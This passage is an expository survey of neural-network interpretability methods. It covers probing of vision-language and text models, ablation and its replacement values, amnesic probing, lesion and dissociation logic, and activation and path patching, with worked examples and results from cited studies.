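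Replacing the language model with a larger one comes close to improving one stage without changing the others. In the related model LLaVA-NEXT, increasing the language model from 7 to 34 billion parameters raised the accuracy of written answers about dog breeds from 31.0% to 49.4%, while the accuracy of the probe on the encoder's output stayed at about 90%. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since each language model has its own connector and joint training.

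Spatial relations gave the opposite pattern. Probes on the encoder and the connector did poorly, and the written answers were right more often. Chandhok and colleagues take this as support for Tong and colleagues' diagnosis, but the probes may have failed to detect relations that were encoded. The language model gets image information only through the encoder, so if its answers are more accurate than the question's wording alone would allow, the encoder's output must contain information that the probes missed. The probes used an average over all patches, which discards much of the information about where things are. A probe that kept the patches separate might have found the relation.

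### Evidence against the connector

Connectors differ in how much they compress. LLaVA's connector outputs one vector for each of 576 patches, whereas Idefics2's reduces 576 to 64 and Qwen2.5-VL's reduces them to 144. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, measured what this step changes by comparing each image's nearest neighbours before and after it:

overlap = (images among the k nearest both before and after the connector) / k

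If two of an image's three nearest neighbours stay the same, the overlap is 67%. The average overlap was around 50% for LLaVA and Idefics2, and about 10% for Qwen2.5-VL.

A stage can rearrange neighbours without losing information, so low overlap doesn't prove that information was lost. For example, among the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the nearest neighbour of (0, 0) is (1, 0). If a stage multiplies every first coordinate by 10, the nearest neighbour of (0, 0) becomes the point at (0, 2). The overlap for (0, 0) at k = 1 is then zero, but dividing the first coordinates by 10 recovers every point exactly.

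Li and colleagues' own retrieval test supports this. They used the vectors of one bird photograph to search for others of the same species. Recall among the first five results fell from 21.8% to 17.2% after LLaVA's connector and from 30.8% to 25.3% after Idefics2's, but it rose from 11.7% to 26.4% after Qwen2.5-VL's, which rearranged the neighbours most. They note that they use "information loss" broadly, to include changes in geometry that a stricter reader would call a discrepancy.

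Their other test comes closer to measuring information loss. They trained a network to reconstruct the encoder's patch vectors from the connector's output, and found that patches with large errors helped predict which questions the models would get wrong. In one photograph, LLaVA misread the fifth number in a row, and several of the patches relevant to the answer had large errors. This evidence is suggestive, but the reconstruction error counts every detail of a patch, including those no question asks about, and a poor reconstruction may reflect the limits of the reconstructing network. The connector may well limit some tasks that depend on fine detail, even though it preserves what Fu and colleagues' matching tasks need.

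### A narrow point in a working model

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, use "bottleneck" for a narrow point. They studied how vision-language models read writing in images, such as signs and labels. For each photograph they made a copy with the writing painted out, ran the model on both, and subtracted the states at a given layer. They then found the directions p₁, p₂, … along which these differences varied most. To test whether reading depends on those directions, they removed them from the state h while the model ran:

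h′ = h − Σ (h · pᵢ) pᵢ

Doing this at layer 18 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-4B cut reading accuracy by 69.6 percentage points, and doing it at layer 2 in InternVL3.5-4B cut it by 75.3 points. Steinberg and Gal relate the difference in depth to the models' designs. The Qwen model feeds visual features into several layers of its language model, whereas InternVL feeds them all in at the start.

Both models read well until the experimenters intervened, so neither result points to a fault. It is also unsurprising that influence passes through layer 18 as a whole, because everything the image contributes to a transformer's answer has to pass through the full set of states at some depth. The point is narrow because removing only a few directions was enough to impair reading.

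The layer with the largest effect varied with the type of image. For Qwen3-VL-4B, using the same directions throughout, it was layer 18 on everyday scenes, layer 30 on a general text-reading benchmark and layer 4 on infographics. The bottleneck was also less localized when the components tested were attention heads. Disabling the 93 heads that attended most selectively to writing reduced reading accuracy by only 8.2 points, compared with 2.1 points for 93 random heads.

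Removing the directions had very different side effects in the two models. In Qwen3-VL-4B, removing five directions from layers 17 to 19 raised counting accuracy from 91.4% to 95.7% and lowered spatial accuracy from 81.5% to 79.5%. In InternVL, removing a single direction at layer 2 lowered counting accuracy from 78.9% to 69.2% and spatial accuracy from 69.2% to 25.0%. The InternVL direction evidently carries much more than information about written text, so it would be misleading to call it a bottleneck for reading alone.

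### Giving the language model the facts

If poor vision causes a model's errors, stating the content of the image in text should remove them. Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, tested this on eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Each image shows a grid of cards, each giving one item's cost, weight, colour, type and compatibility with other items. The model must choose a set that stays within budget and meets all the other conditions. With eight cards, it must pick three, and only one of the 56 possible sets is valid.

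Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly when it saw the cards one at a time, but it chose a valid set from the eight-card image only 19.75% of the time. When Dai and colleagues gave it the same facts in text form, it succeeded 33.50% of the time. Better vision might have prevented some of the failures, but about two thirds of the answers were wrong even with perfect information. Text is not always the easier input, since Gemma-3-12B did worse with text than with images.

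Reading one card at a time might be easier than reading a full grid, so Dai and colleagues also asked about individual cards while showing the model the whole grid. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered every question about all eight cards correctly on 362 of 400 grids. On those 362, it chose a valid set 5.80% of the time. So the model can extract each fact from the image when asked, but it may not extract them all while choosing a set.

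Dai and colleagues used two further variations to narrow down the difficulty. In the first, the question described the three target items and asked only for their labels. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 97.50% of the time, so finding items in the grid was not the main problem. In the second, they kept only one kind of condition at a time. The model met the colour and type conditions 95.25% of the time, the budgets 49.50%, and the compatibility conditions 29.75%. With all the conditions in force, it succeeded 13.25% of the time.

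The product of the three separate rates is 14%, close to the combined result. A model that met each kind of condition independently would do about this well, so the overall failure could occur without the gap in integrating evidence that Dai and colleagues describe. The comparison is rough because dropping conditions makes more sets valid, which makes a lucky guess more likely.

Dai and colleagues also supplied correct input inside the network by copying states from a run on a grid that the model solved into a run on an altered grid that it failed. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B with four cards, replacing the states at all prompt positions rescued 96% of the failures at the first block of the language model, 88% at block 24 and 3% at block 27. The first-block result does not help locate the failure, because replacing all the states there is almost the same as showing the model the grid it solved. The drop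 between blocks 24 and 27 indicates how late in the network the prompt's states can still change the decision. Dai and colleagues therefore call this a window for recovery and do not claim that the error begins there.

### Readable answers that text models do not give

Text-only language models can also hold an answer in readable form and give a different one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) used prompts that assign one word to a first key and another to a second, with filler text after each, and then ask for the first key's value. There are about 50 candidate words, so guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

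They split the model's errors with two margins:

gate margin = highest logit of any candidate − highest logit of any other token

value margin = logit of the right candidate − highest logit of any wrong candidate

If the gate margin is negative, the model produces no candidate. If the gate margin is positive but the value margin is negative, it produces the wrong candidate.

With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly on 20.0% of trials. Karim and colleagues trained a linear probe on the final-layer states from trials where the model gave the wrong candidate, and the probe identified the right one with an accuracy of 0.739. With 512 tokens of filler, the probe's accuracy fell to 0.390. In a second task, where the prompt gives one key several values in turn and asks for the first, it was 0.354 with 256 tokens and 0.124 with 512. All four accuracies are above chance, but in the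 hardest setting the probe failed on most of the model's errors. For those errors, the evidence does not show whether the model ignored the value or its final state no longer held it in a form the probe could read.

Karim and colleagues also made the input easier by restating the correct pairing every 128 tokens. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. This shows that the model can do the task when the evidence is close by, but the model could have either lost the distant evidence or kept it without using it, since a fresh copy would help equally in both cases. Restating the pairing failed once, on the second task with 2,048 tokens of filler, where a Llama model went only from 0% to 0.3% because it had stopped producing candidate words at all.

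In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested models on questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as a story in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In every model tested, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a linear probe was at least 96.9% accurate at recovering the answer that the premises support. The models' own Yes or No answers were right between 35% and 53% of the time.

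Ding and Zhang acknowledge a confound in the main test, where the question format partly gives away the label. They therefore wrote a more controlled set of items that separates direct causes from correlations and shared causes. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe and the model itself were both right on all of these items, so the items that best support the probe show no gap between the model's internal state and its answer.

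The paper's strongest evidence for non-use comes from changing the answer format. On the questions that contradict common sense, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.263 when it had to answer Yes or No, and 0.988 when it had to choose between an arrow from the first event to the second and the reverse. The model extracts the answer itself, without an external probe. However, the question differs slightly between the two formats, so the model may compute something in one that it does not compute in the other.

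Attempts to correct the Yes or No answer by editing the model's internal state had less success. Changing the state along the direction that separates the two answers shifted accuracy by at most 0.025. Replacing the whole state at layer 27 with the state from a similar common-sense question corrected 24 of 42 wrong answers, but random guessing would correct about 21. Layer 27 is also so close to the output that the replacement may mostly copy in the other question's answer.

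A model can also fail because an intermediate fact becomes available too late. To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model must first identify John Lennon and then recall whom he married. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) found in *Hopping Too Late* that models resolve the two steps in order, with the second in later layers. If the first step finishes late, the layers that could supply the second fact may already have run.

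The experimenters tested this by back-patching, which copies a state from a later layer into an earlier layer of the same model and reruns the layers in between. This gives the earlier layers a result that is normally unavailable to them. For many questions that the models had answered wrongly, some choice of layers produced the right answer, which suggests that the knowledge was present and the order of processing was the problem. But the experimenters tried many pairs of layers and counted a question as corrected if any pair produced the right answer. A fair estimate of the effect has to subtract the questions that an equally wide search with irrelevant states would also correct.

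## Necessity: removing a component

Ablation tests whether a network needs a component by replacing the component's output with an uninformative value. The ablation effect is the intact network's score, such as its accuracy or mean logit difference, minus its score after the replacement. A large effect means the network, with its current weights, depends on the component for the measured behaviour on the tested inputs. A component with a small effect may still contribute to the behaviour, because other components may compensate for its loss.

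In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) subtract in the other direction because they measure loss, which rises as performance falls. They also compare the ablated model's predictions with those of the intact model rather than with the correct answers, so removing a component that causes mistakes also counts as damage.

### The replacement value

An experimenter cannot simply leave a component out, because later layers compute with whatever numbers stand in its place. Suppose a neuron computes

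score = a + 2t − 10

and the network answers "yes" if the score is positive. The number t is 1 when the right answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no". The number a comes from another component, and is 9 or 11 depending on some detail that has nothing to do with the question. The network is always right. Fixing a at its mean, 10, changes none of the answers. Fixing it at 0 makes every score negative, so the network always answers "no", and if half the right answers are "yes", accuracy falls to 50%. The component carries no information about the answer, yet zeroing it costs 50 percentage points.

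Replacing a component's output can harm performance by passing later layers signals that resemble those of a different input, or a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Li and Janson call this spoofing. They distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information that the component carried about the input. A test of necessity should measure the effect of deletion, but every replacement can add some spoofing.

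| Replacement | What it removes | How far it takes the network from its usual states |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | All information about the input, and the component's constant contribution | Often far, because outputs are seldom close to zero |
| Mean over a dataset | All information about the input | Usually less far, but the mean may never occur: a component that outputs only 5 or −5 has mean 0 |
| Output on another input, drawn at random | All information about this input, while adding information about the other | The value is normal, but may conflict with the rest of the state |
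| Output on a counterfactual prompt | Only what differs between the two prompts | Usually little, because most of the tokens match |
| Optimised constant | All information about the input | As little harm as any constant can do |

Replacing a component's output with a random draw disturbs the state more than replacing it with the mean. If the output has variance σ² around its mean, the difference between two independent outputs has variance 2σ², so the typical disturbance is about √2 times as large.

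Li and Janson propose replacing the component's output with an optimised constant. Let g(a) be the average loss when the component always outputs a, and let a* be the value that minimises g. If the replacement is instead drawn at random, independently of the input, the expected loss is an average of g over the values drawn, which cannot be lower than g(a*). So no replacement that is independent of the input does less damage than a*, and any damage beyond that of a* must come from spoofing. Li and Janson search for a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

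They compared the methods on every attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 small, using the Mary and John task. For the median component, the optimised constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the mean, and 17.7% as much as a random draw. Most of the measured effect of zeroing a component could therefore be avoided without giving the model any information about the prompt. The methods also produced different rankings of the components, and the rank correlation with counterfactual replacement was 0.590 for zero and 0.907 for the optimised constant.

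Replacing a component with an optimised constant tests whether the network needs the component's information about the input, while zeroing it tests whether the network needs the component at all. In the example above, the component supplies the 10 that the neuron subtracts. The optimised constant keeps supplying that 10, whereas zeroing the component removes it and so shows that the network depends on it.

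### Removing information instead of a unit

In some networks, removing a single unit substantially impairs a capability. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes an experiment that removed each of an Italian language model's 1,300 recurrent units in turn and tested whether verbs still agreed with their subjects. Removing one particular unit reduced accuracy from 94% to 75% on sentences with a singular noun between a plural subject and its verb, but only from 98% to 95% when the subject was singular and the noun plural. For agreement in gender, removing three units brought the average accuracy of 20 such models close to chance.

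Other networks spread a distinction over so many units that no single one is necessary. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), some units of a language model separated function words such as "the" from content words such as "dog". Removing one such unit's output changed the next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a measure of log-probability). The recommended alternative is to remove the direction that encodes the distinction, which removes the distinction from all the units at once.

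Amnesic probing applies this idea to any property that a linear probe can read. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, train a probe with weights W to predict the property from a state h, then project h onto the space where that probe's weighted sums are all zero:

h′ = Ph, with WPh = 0

A new probe may still be able to predict the property from other directions. The procedure therefore trains another probe on the projected states, removes its directions too, and repeats until a new probe is about as accurate as always choosing the most common label. The network then computes its output from the final projected states.

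Deleting many directions would harm a network whatever they encoded, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted an equal number of random directions. They worked with BERT's 768-dimensional final states and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. With nothing deleted, it was right 94% of the time.

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy, random directions deleted | Word accuracy, property deleted |
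|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The evidence that the model uses a property is clearest for coarse part of speech, because random deletion lowered performance by about 4 points and targeted deletion lowered it by 32. The drop for grammatical relations was larger but is less informative, because the deletion removed 738 of 768 dimensions and random deletion did almost as much harm.

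Phrase starts were easy to decode, but removing that information slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance had a magnitude of only about 0.09 (p = 0.871). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the result for phrase starts alone shows that a property can be easy to decode at a stage where word prediction does not depend on it.

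That conclusion holds for words that BERT could see in its input. When the experimenters hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, deleting phrase starts and ends lowered performance by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than random deletion did.

Deleting one property can also remove others that correlate with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the true labels back and retrained its output step. For coarse part of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%, above its original level, partly because the labels and retraining help even an undamaged model. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the deletion had removed more than the property itself.

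*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that, in a retest, deleting random directions did more harm than the original procedure in two of three cases. Two methods that change the states less passed this control in all three cases. Mean projection deletes only the directions along which the average states for different labels differ, which for two labels is a single direction. LEACE makes the smallest change to the states, in the least-squares sense, that prevents linear probes from recovering the property. Both can leave behind information that only non-linear computation could use, so a small effect does not show that the network doesn't use the property.

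### Damage to one ability or to all

If removing a component harms every task, the component does not specifically support one capability, so researchers compare the effects of removal across tasks. In a single dissociation, removing a component impairs one task and leaves another intact. This can happen even if both tasks use the same mechanism, because damaging that mechanism may impair only the harder task.

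In a double dissociation, removing component A impairs task 1 but not task 2, and removing component B impairs task 2 but not task 1. A difference in difficulty cannot explain both results, because task 1 would have to be more fragile than task 2 in one case and less fragile in the other. Neuropsychologists have traditionally taken this pattern in patients as a sign of separate modules, each dedicated to one function.

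David Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) showed that damaging two components can impair different abilities even when neither component is dedicated to one ability. He analysed a network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. One set of connections led from spelling to meaning, and another, the clean-up pathway, corrected noisy patterns of meaning. Damage to the route from spelling to meaning impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, while severe damage to the clean-up pathway impaired concrete words more. Yet the network used both pathways to read both kinds of word.

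The difference came from how the network represented the words. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so the clean-up pathway could restore them better from a damaged input, but these words also relied more on that pathway. Labelling the two pathways "abstract words" and "concrete words" would have misdescribed both, although they had different functions. Plaut also found that lesions of equal size at the same site could have quite different effects, so a dissociation between two individual cases may be partly due to chance.

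Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the reasoning behind lesion studies on a system whose workings are fully known. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and observed the effect on three behaviours, the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others stopped only one game when disabled.

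The transistors that only Donkey Kong needed belong to general-purpose circuits, such as those that add numbers, so calling one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading. The other games could run without that particular operation. The lesion correctly identified a part that the game needed, but three games were too few to show what the part does, because a fourth game that used the same operation would have failed too.

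Ablation may still be informative about neural networks despite this experiment. Jonas and Kording scored each lesion by whether a game would run. A graded score and measurements of intermediate states can separate explanations that a pass-or-fail result cannot. A trained network also differs from a chip in which each transistor has a fixed place in a designed circuit. The warning about labels still applies, because benchmarks cover only a sample of a model's abilities, just as the three games covered only a sample of the processor's.

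### Selective units

Researchers often choose what to remove by looking for units that respond mainly to one kind of input. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested whether such units matter more than others in image classifiers. They measured selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is a unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest its mean over all the other classes. A unit that averages 9 on dogs and 1 elsewhere scores 0.8. When the experimenters removed units, selectivity was a poor guide to how much accuracy the network lost.

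The choice of score can hide some of a selective unit's importance. On a test with 1,000 equally common classes, removing a unit that matters for only one class can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Hu and colleagues also cite later work in which manipulating readable units changed a network's behaviour. Researchers can use selectivity to choose which units to test, but they have to run the test to learn how selectivity relates to importance.

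AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a procedure that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They gave language models 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the state after each transformer block. They counted each number in these states as a unit, so Llama-3-8B has 131,072 units. The "language units" were those whose activation was most reliably higher for sentences than for non-word strings.

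The experimenters removed these units from ten models and tested the models on three language benchmarks. Removing the top 0.125% caused a large drop in scores, with a standardised effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units. After losing the top 1%, Mistral-7B could no longer complete "The quick brown fox" and produced a string of repeated fragments. It still finished the sentence when an equal number of random units were removed instead.

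This shows that the selected units matter more than random ones, but not that they matter only for language. People with damage confined to the brain's language areas can lose much of their language while keeping arithmetic and general reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that they found no such dissociation in the models, because a model that cannot process sentences fails every task posed in words.

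Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, offer another explanation. A few units in language models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. A search for large differences in activation is prone to select these outliers, and merely storing them with less precision makes models perform very badly. Setting them to zero could therefore severely impair a model even if they are unrelated to language. Random samples of units would contain few outliers, so the random control does not rule out this explanation.

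*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) reports that removing the 1% of units that responded most to each grammatical phenomenon reduced performance by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units. However, the losses were not significantly larger for phenomena that engaged the same units more consistently across sentences.

The method did worse on abilities other than language. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) looked for units involved in mathematics and in theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe. The researchers contrasted ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs to find theory-of-mind units, and hard sums with easy ones to find mathematics units. They then zeroed the most active 1% of units, the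 least active 1%, or a random 1%, in 11 language models and 5 vision-language models.

Removing the most active units did not do significantly more harm than both controls on any of the six benchmarks. On a set of competition mathematics problems, removing the least active units did the most harm. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing the mathematics units had a larger effect than removing the theory-of-mind units. The results therefore do not show even a single dissociation in the expected direction. The small sets of stories and sums may partly explain this. Zeroing may also have contributed, because the "least active" units may have included some with large negative activations, and setting those to zero would be a large disturbance.

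### Disturbances of equal size

Random units are a weak control when the chosen units have larger activations or are at more sensitive points in the network. Kousar and Zia (2026) hold both size and position constant in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process image patches in sequence and carry a running state from one patch to the next.

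Replacing a block's output x with its mean x̄ adds the disturbance Δ = x̄ − x to the residual stream. For the control, Kousar and Zia added the same numbers in the same place but shuffled them among the entries of the vector. The shuffled disturbance is exactly as large as the real one, but its direction no longer matches what the block computed. The content effect is the remaining difference:

content effect = accuracy lost to ablation − accuracy lost to the shuffled disturbance

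The test used 50,000 images. In the smallest MambaVision model, removing the block that an ordinary analysis would rank as most important lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, the largest drop for any block. Shuffled disturbances in the same place lowered it by 1.29 points on average. Over all 12 blocks, the mean content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to 0.016. The accuracy lost by removing one block therefore mostly reflected how sensitive the network is to any disturbance of that size at that position.

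The test did find content effects in two classifiers that use only attention. Ablation reduced performance by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled control in DeiT-Small, and by up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T. However, shuffling can be too harsh. In DeiT-Small's first layer, it reduced performance by 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation, possibly because shuffling moves large values into entries that are normally small. Kousar and Zia therefore added a control that randomly flips signs but leaves every value in its own entry. For MambaVision, this control gave nearly the same result as shuffling.

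MambaVision's content effects are small partly because removing its blocks does little damage, 0.34 points on average in the smallest model compared with 1.66 in Swin-T and 2.10 in DeiT-Small. Kousar and Zia also divided the typical content effect by the typical damage, which gave 0.20 for the smallest MambaVision model, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small. By this measure, MambaVision resembles Swin-T.

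A block with a small content effect may still compute something useful. Removing all six attention blocks at once caused a drop of 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for shuffled disturbances of the same sizes that also preserved the alignment between the blocks' disturbances. The attention blocks together supply something the network needs, although removing them one at a time barely reveals it.

### Sudden and lasting removal

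The zebra finch experiments show that timing matters as well. Silencing a brain region disrupted the birds' song, but destroying it did so only temporarily. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute Off-Target Effects of Neural Circuit Manipulations*, traced the difference to HVC, a second region that helps to control song and receives input from the first. Silencing the first region immediately disturbed activity in HVC. After a permanent lesion, this disturbance disappeared within 48 hours and the song recovered too, so the birds could sing without the first region once HVC had adjusted to its absence.

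Ablating a component while keeping the network's weights fixed resembles suddenly silencing a brain region, because later components cannot adapt to the loss. Removing the component and then retraining the rest would be closer to a lesion that the brain has had time to adapt to. If retraining restored performance, the network could learn to do without the component, even though it originally depended on it.

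## Mediation and sufficiency: swapping activations between runs

Ablation tests what a network loses without a component. Researchers use activation patching to test how much of a behaviour a component can produce. They copy the component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another, and measure what Judea Pearl called an indirect effect.

### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients with headaches take aspirin, and aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The drug then acts on the disease both directly and through a mediator, the aspirin. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) defines the two effects in a way that works even when they do not sum to the total effect.

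Let x be no treatment and x′ treatment. M(x) is the amount of aspirin the patient takes under x, and Y(x, m) is the outcome under x with an amount m of aspirin. Then

total effect = Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

direct effect = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x))

indirect effect = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

For the direct effect, the patient takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. For the indirect effect, the patient goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) points out that Robins and Greenland had already defined the direct effect in 1992, calling it "pure", and that Pearl renamed it "natural".

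Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. The drug cures this patient, so the total effect is 1. The direct effect is 0 because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the indirect effect is 0 too. The whole effect comes from combining the two, so neither the direct nor the indirect effect includes it.

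A researcher can measure Y(x, M(x′)) in a neural network by running the model on x′, recording M(x′), and then running the model on x with M set to that value. A doctor cannot measure it for an individual patient, because the doctor cannot know how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied these definitions to language models. After "The nurse said that", a GPT-2 model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. They measured bias as the ratio of "he" to "she", here about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. They expressed effects as proportional changes, so the total effect on this prompt was 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the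 neuron to the value it takes when the prompt contains "man" instead.

"Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis" studies attention heads with sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the continuation shows whether the model links "she" to the nurse or the farmer. The alternative input replaces "she" with "he", and the mediators are the heads' attention weights. In GPT-2 small, changing 10 heads together had as large an effect as changing all 144.

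Vig and colleagues took this as evidence that a small part of the network carries the bias. But many of the remaining heads reduced the effect, so ten heads with positive effects can match the net effect of all 144 even if the others are active and partly cancel out.

They also compared the effect of changing all the heads at once with the sum of the heads' separate effects. The two differed by 0.7% to 11.3%, so the heads acted almost independently. Components need not act independently, as the example of Pearl's patient shows.

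### Patching the Mary and John prompt

On the Mary and John prompt, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and save the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, in which "Mary gave" replaces "John gave", so that the right answer is now "John". Record the logit difference, still computed as logit(Mary) − logit(John).
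3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with its saved value from the clean run. Later components compute as usual.
4. Record the new logit difference, and repeat the third step for every other head.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put the result on a common scale:

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

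where LD is the logit difference. Suppose it is 3.5 on the clean prompt, −3.5 on the corrupted prompt and −1.4 after patching one head. The recovery is 2.1 / 7, or 0.3. In Pearl's terms, with the corrupted prompt as x and the clean prompt as x′, this is the head's indirect effect divided by the total effect. A head that works against the right answer gets a negative score.

Patching can detect only components whose activations differ between the two prompts, so Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend choosing the corrupted prompt according to the property under study. Suppose the original prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Changing only the second "John" to "Mary" changes both the right answer and its position in the opening clause, from first to second. The corrupted prompt "When John and Mary went to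 the store, Mary gave a drink to" changes the right answer but keeps it in first position. A head that tracks only the position of the right answer would therefore be detectable with the first corrupted prompt but not with the second.

### Noising and denoising

The procedure above is denoising, which copies clean activations into a corrupted run. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run. For a component M,

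denoising gain = Y(corrupted, M(clean)) − Y(corrupted, M(corrupted))

noising loss = Y(clean, M(clean)) − Y(clean, M(corrupted))

The denoising gain is M's indirect effect. To interpret the noising loss, add and subtract Y(corrupted, M(corrupted)), which gives

noising loss = total effect − direct effect

where the direct effect is whatever reaches the output without passing through M. The two quantities are equal when direct and indirect effects add up to the total, as they do in a linear network. Otherwise they can differ as much as possible, as two tiny networks show.

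In both networks, components A and B each copy the input, which is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. One network outputs A OR B, and the other outputs A AND B.

| Intervention | Output of A OR B | Output of A AND B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, no patch | 1 | 1 |
| Clean run, noise A alone | 1 | 0 |
| Clean run, noise both | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run, no patch | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run, denoise A alone | 1 | 0 |
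| Corrupted run, denoise both | 1 | 1 |

In the OR network, noising A or B alone doesn't change the output, while denoising either one restores it completely. In the AND network, noising either one destroys the output, while denoising either one has no effect. A researcher who only noised single components would miss both A and B in the OR network, and one who only denoised them would miss both in the AND network. Pearl's patient corresponds to the AND network, with the drug and the aspirin as the two components.

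Denoising A and noising B leave these networks in the same state, with A at 1 and B at 0. In the OR network the output is then 1, which shows that A is sufficient and B is unnecessary. The two experiments are equivalent here because A and B are the only routes from input to output. In a transformer, many other components also differ between the runs, so the two experiments usually produce different states.

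If denoising a component restores the behaviour, its clean activation is sufficient for the behaviour when the rest of the run starts from the corrupted prompt. If noising a component destroys the behaviour, its clean activation is necessary when everything else starts from the clean prompt. A small effect in either direction does not rule out that the component contributes. Testing pairs of components would reveal more, but GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and there are far more groups of three or more.

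A component can be sufficient in this sense even if it normally depends on earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the vectors of both words as necessary. Denoising restores the answer only when applied to the neuron, because the neuron's clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps.

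### Path patching

Suppose patching head A raises the logit difference by 2, and patching a later head B also raises it. A might affect the answer only through B, or it might contribute 1 directly and 1 through B. Patching whole components cannot distinguish these cases, because a change to A's output reaches every later component.

Path patching changes A's output for only one of the components that read it. Each component's input is a sum, so the researcher can replace A's term in the chosen component's input and leave it unchanged everywhere else. To test A's direct path to the output, the researcher replaces A's term in the final sum while B and the other later components keep the outputs they had without the patch. In the example, this changes the logit difference by 0 if A acts only through B, and by 1 if A also contributes directly.

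Pearl had described the same kind of intervention for causal models in general. To isolate one route among several, he changed the inputs each variable receives along that route and kept its other inputs at their original values. Holding a whole variable constant would also have blocked the route under study.

Noising and denoising also differ when applied to paths. In the "Nobel Peace" example, denoising the path from "Nobel" to the head and the path from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to restore the answer, because the head then passes its restored output to the neuron. A researcher who instead noises every path that the answer doesn't need must leave three paths clean, because the path from the head to the neuron must also stay intact.

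### Attribution patching

Testing each of GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons takes 36,864 patched runs for every pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation that networks also use in training to find how a score responds to small changes. For denoising,

estimated gain = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂m/∂a

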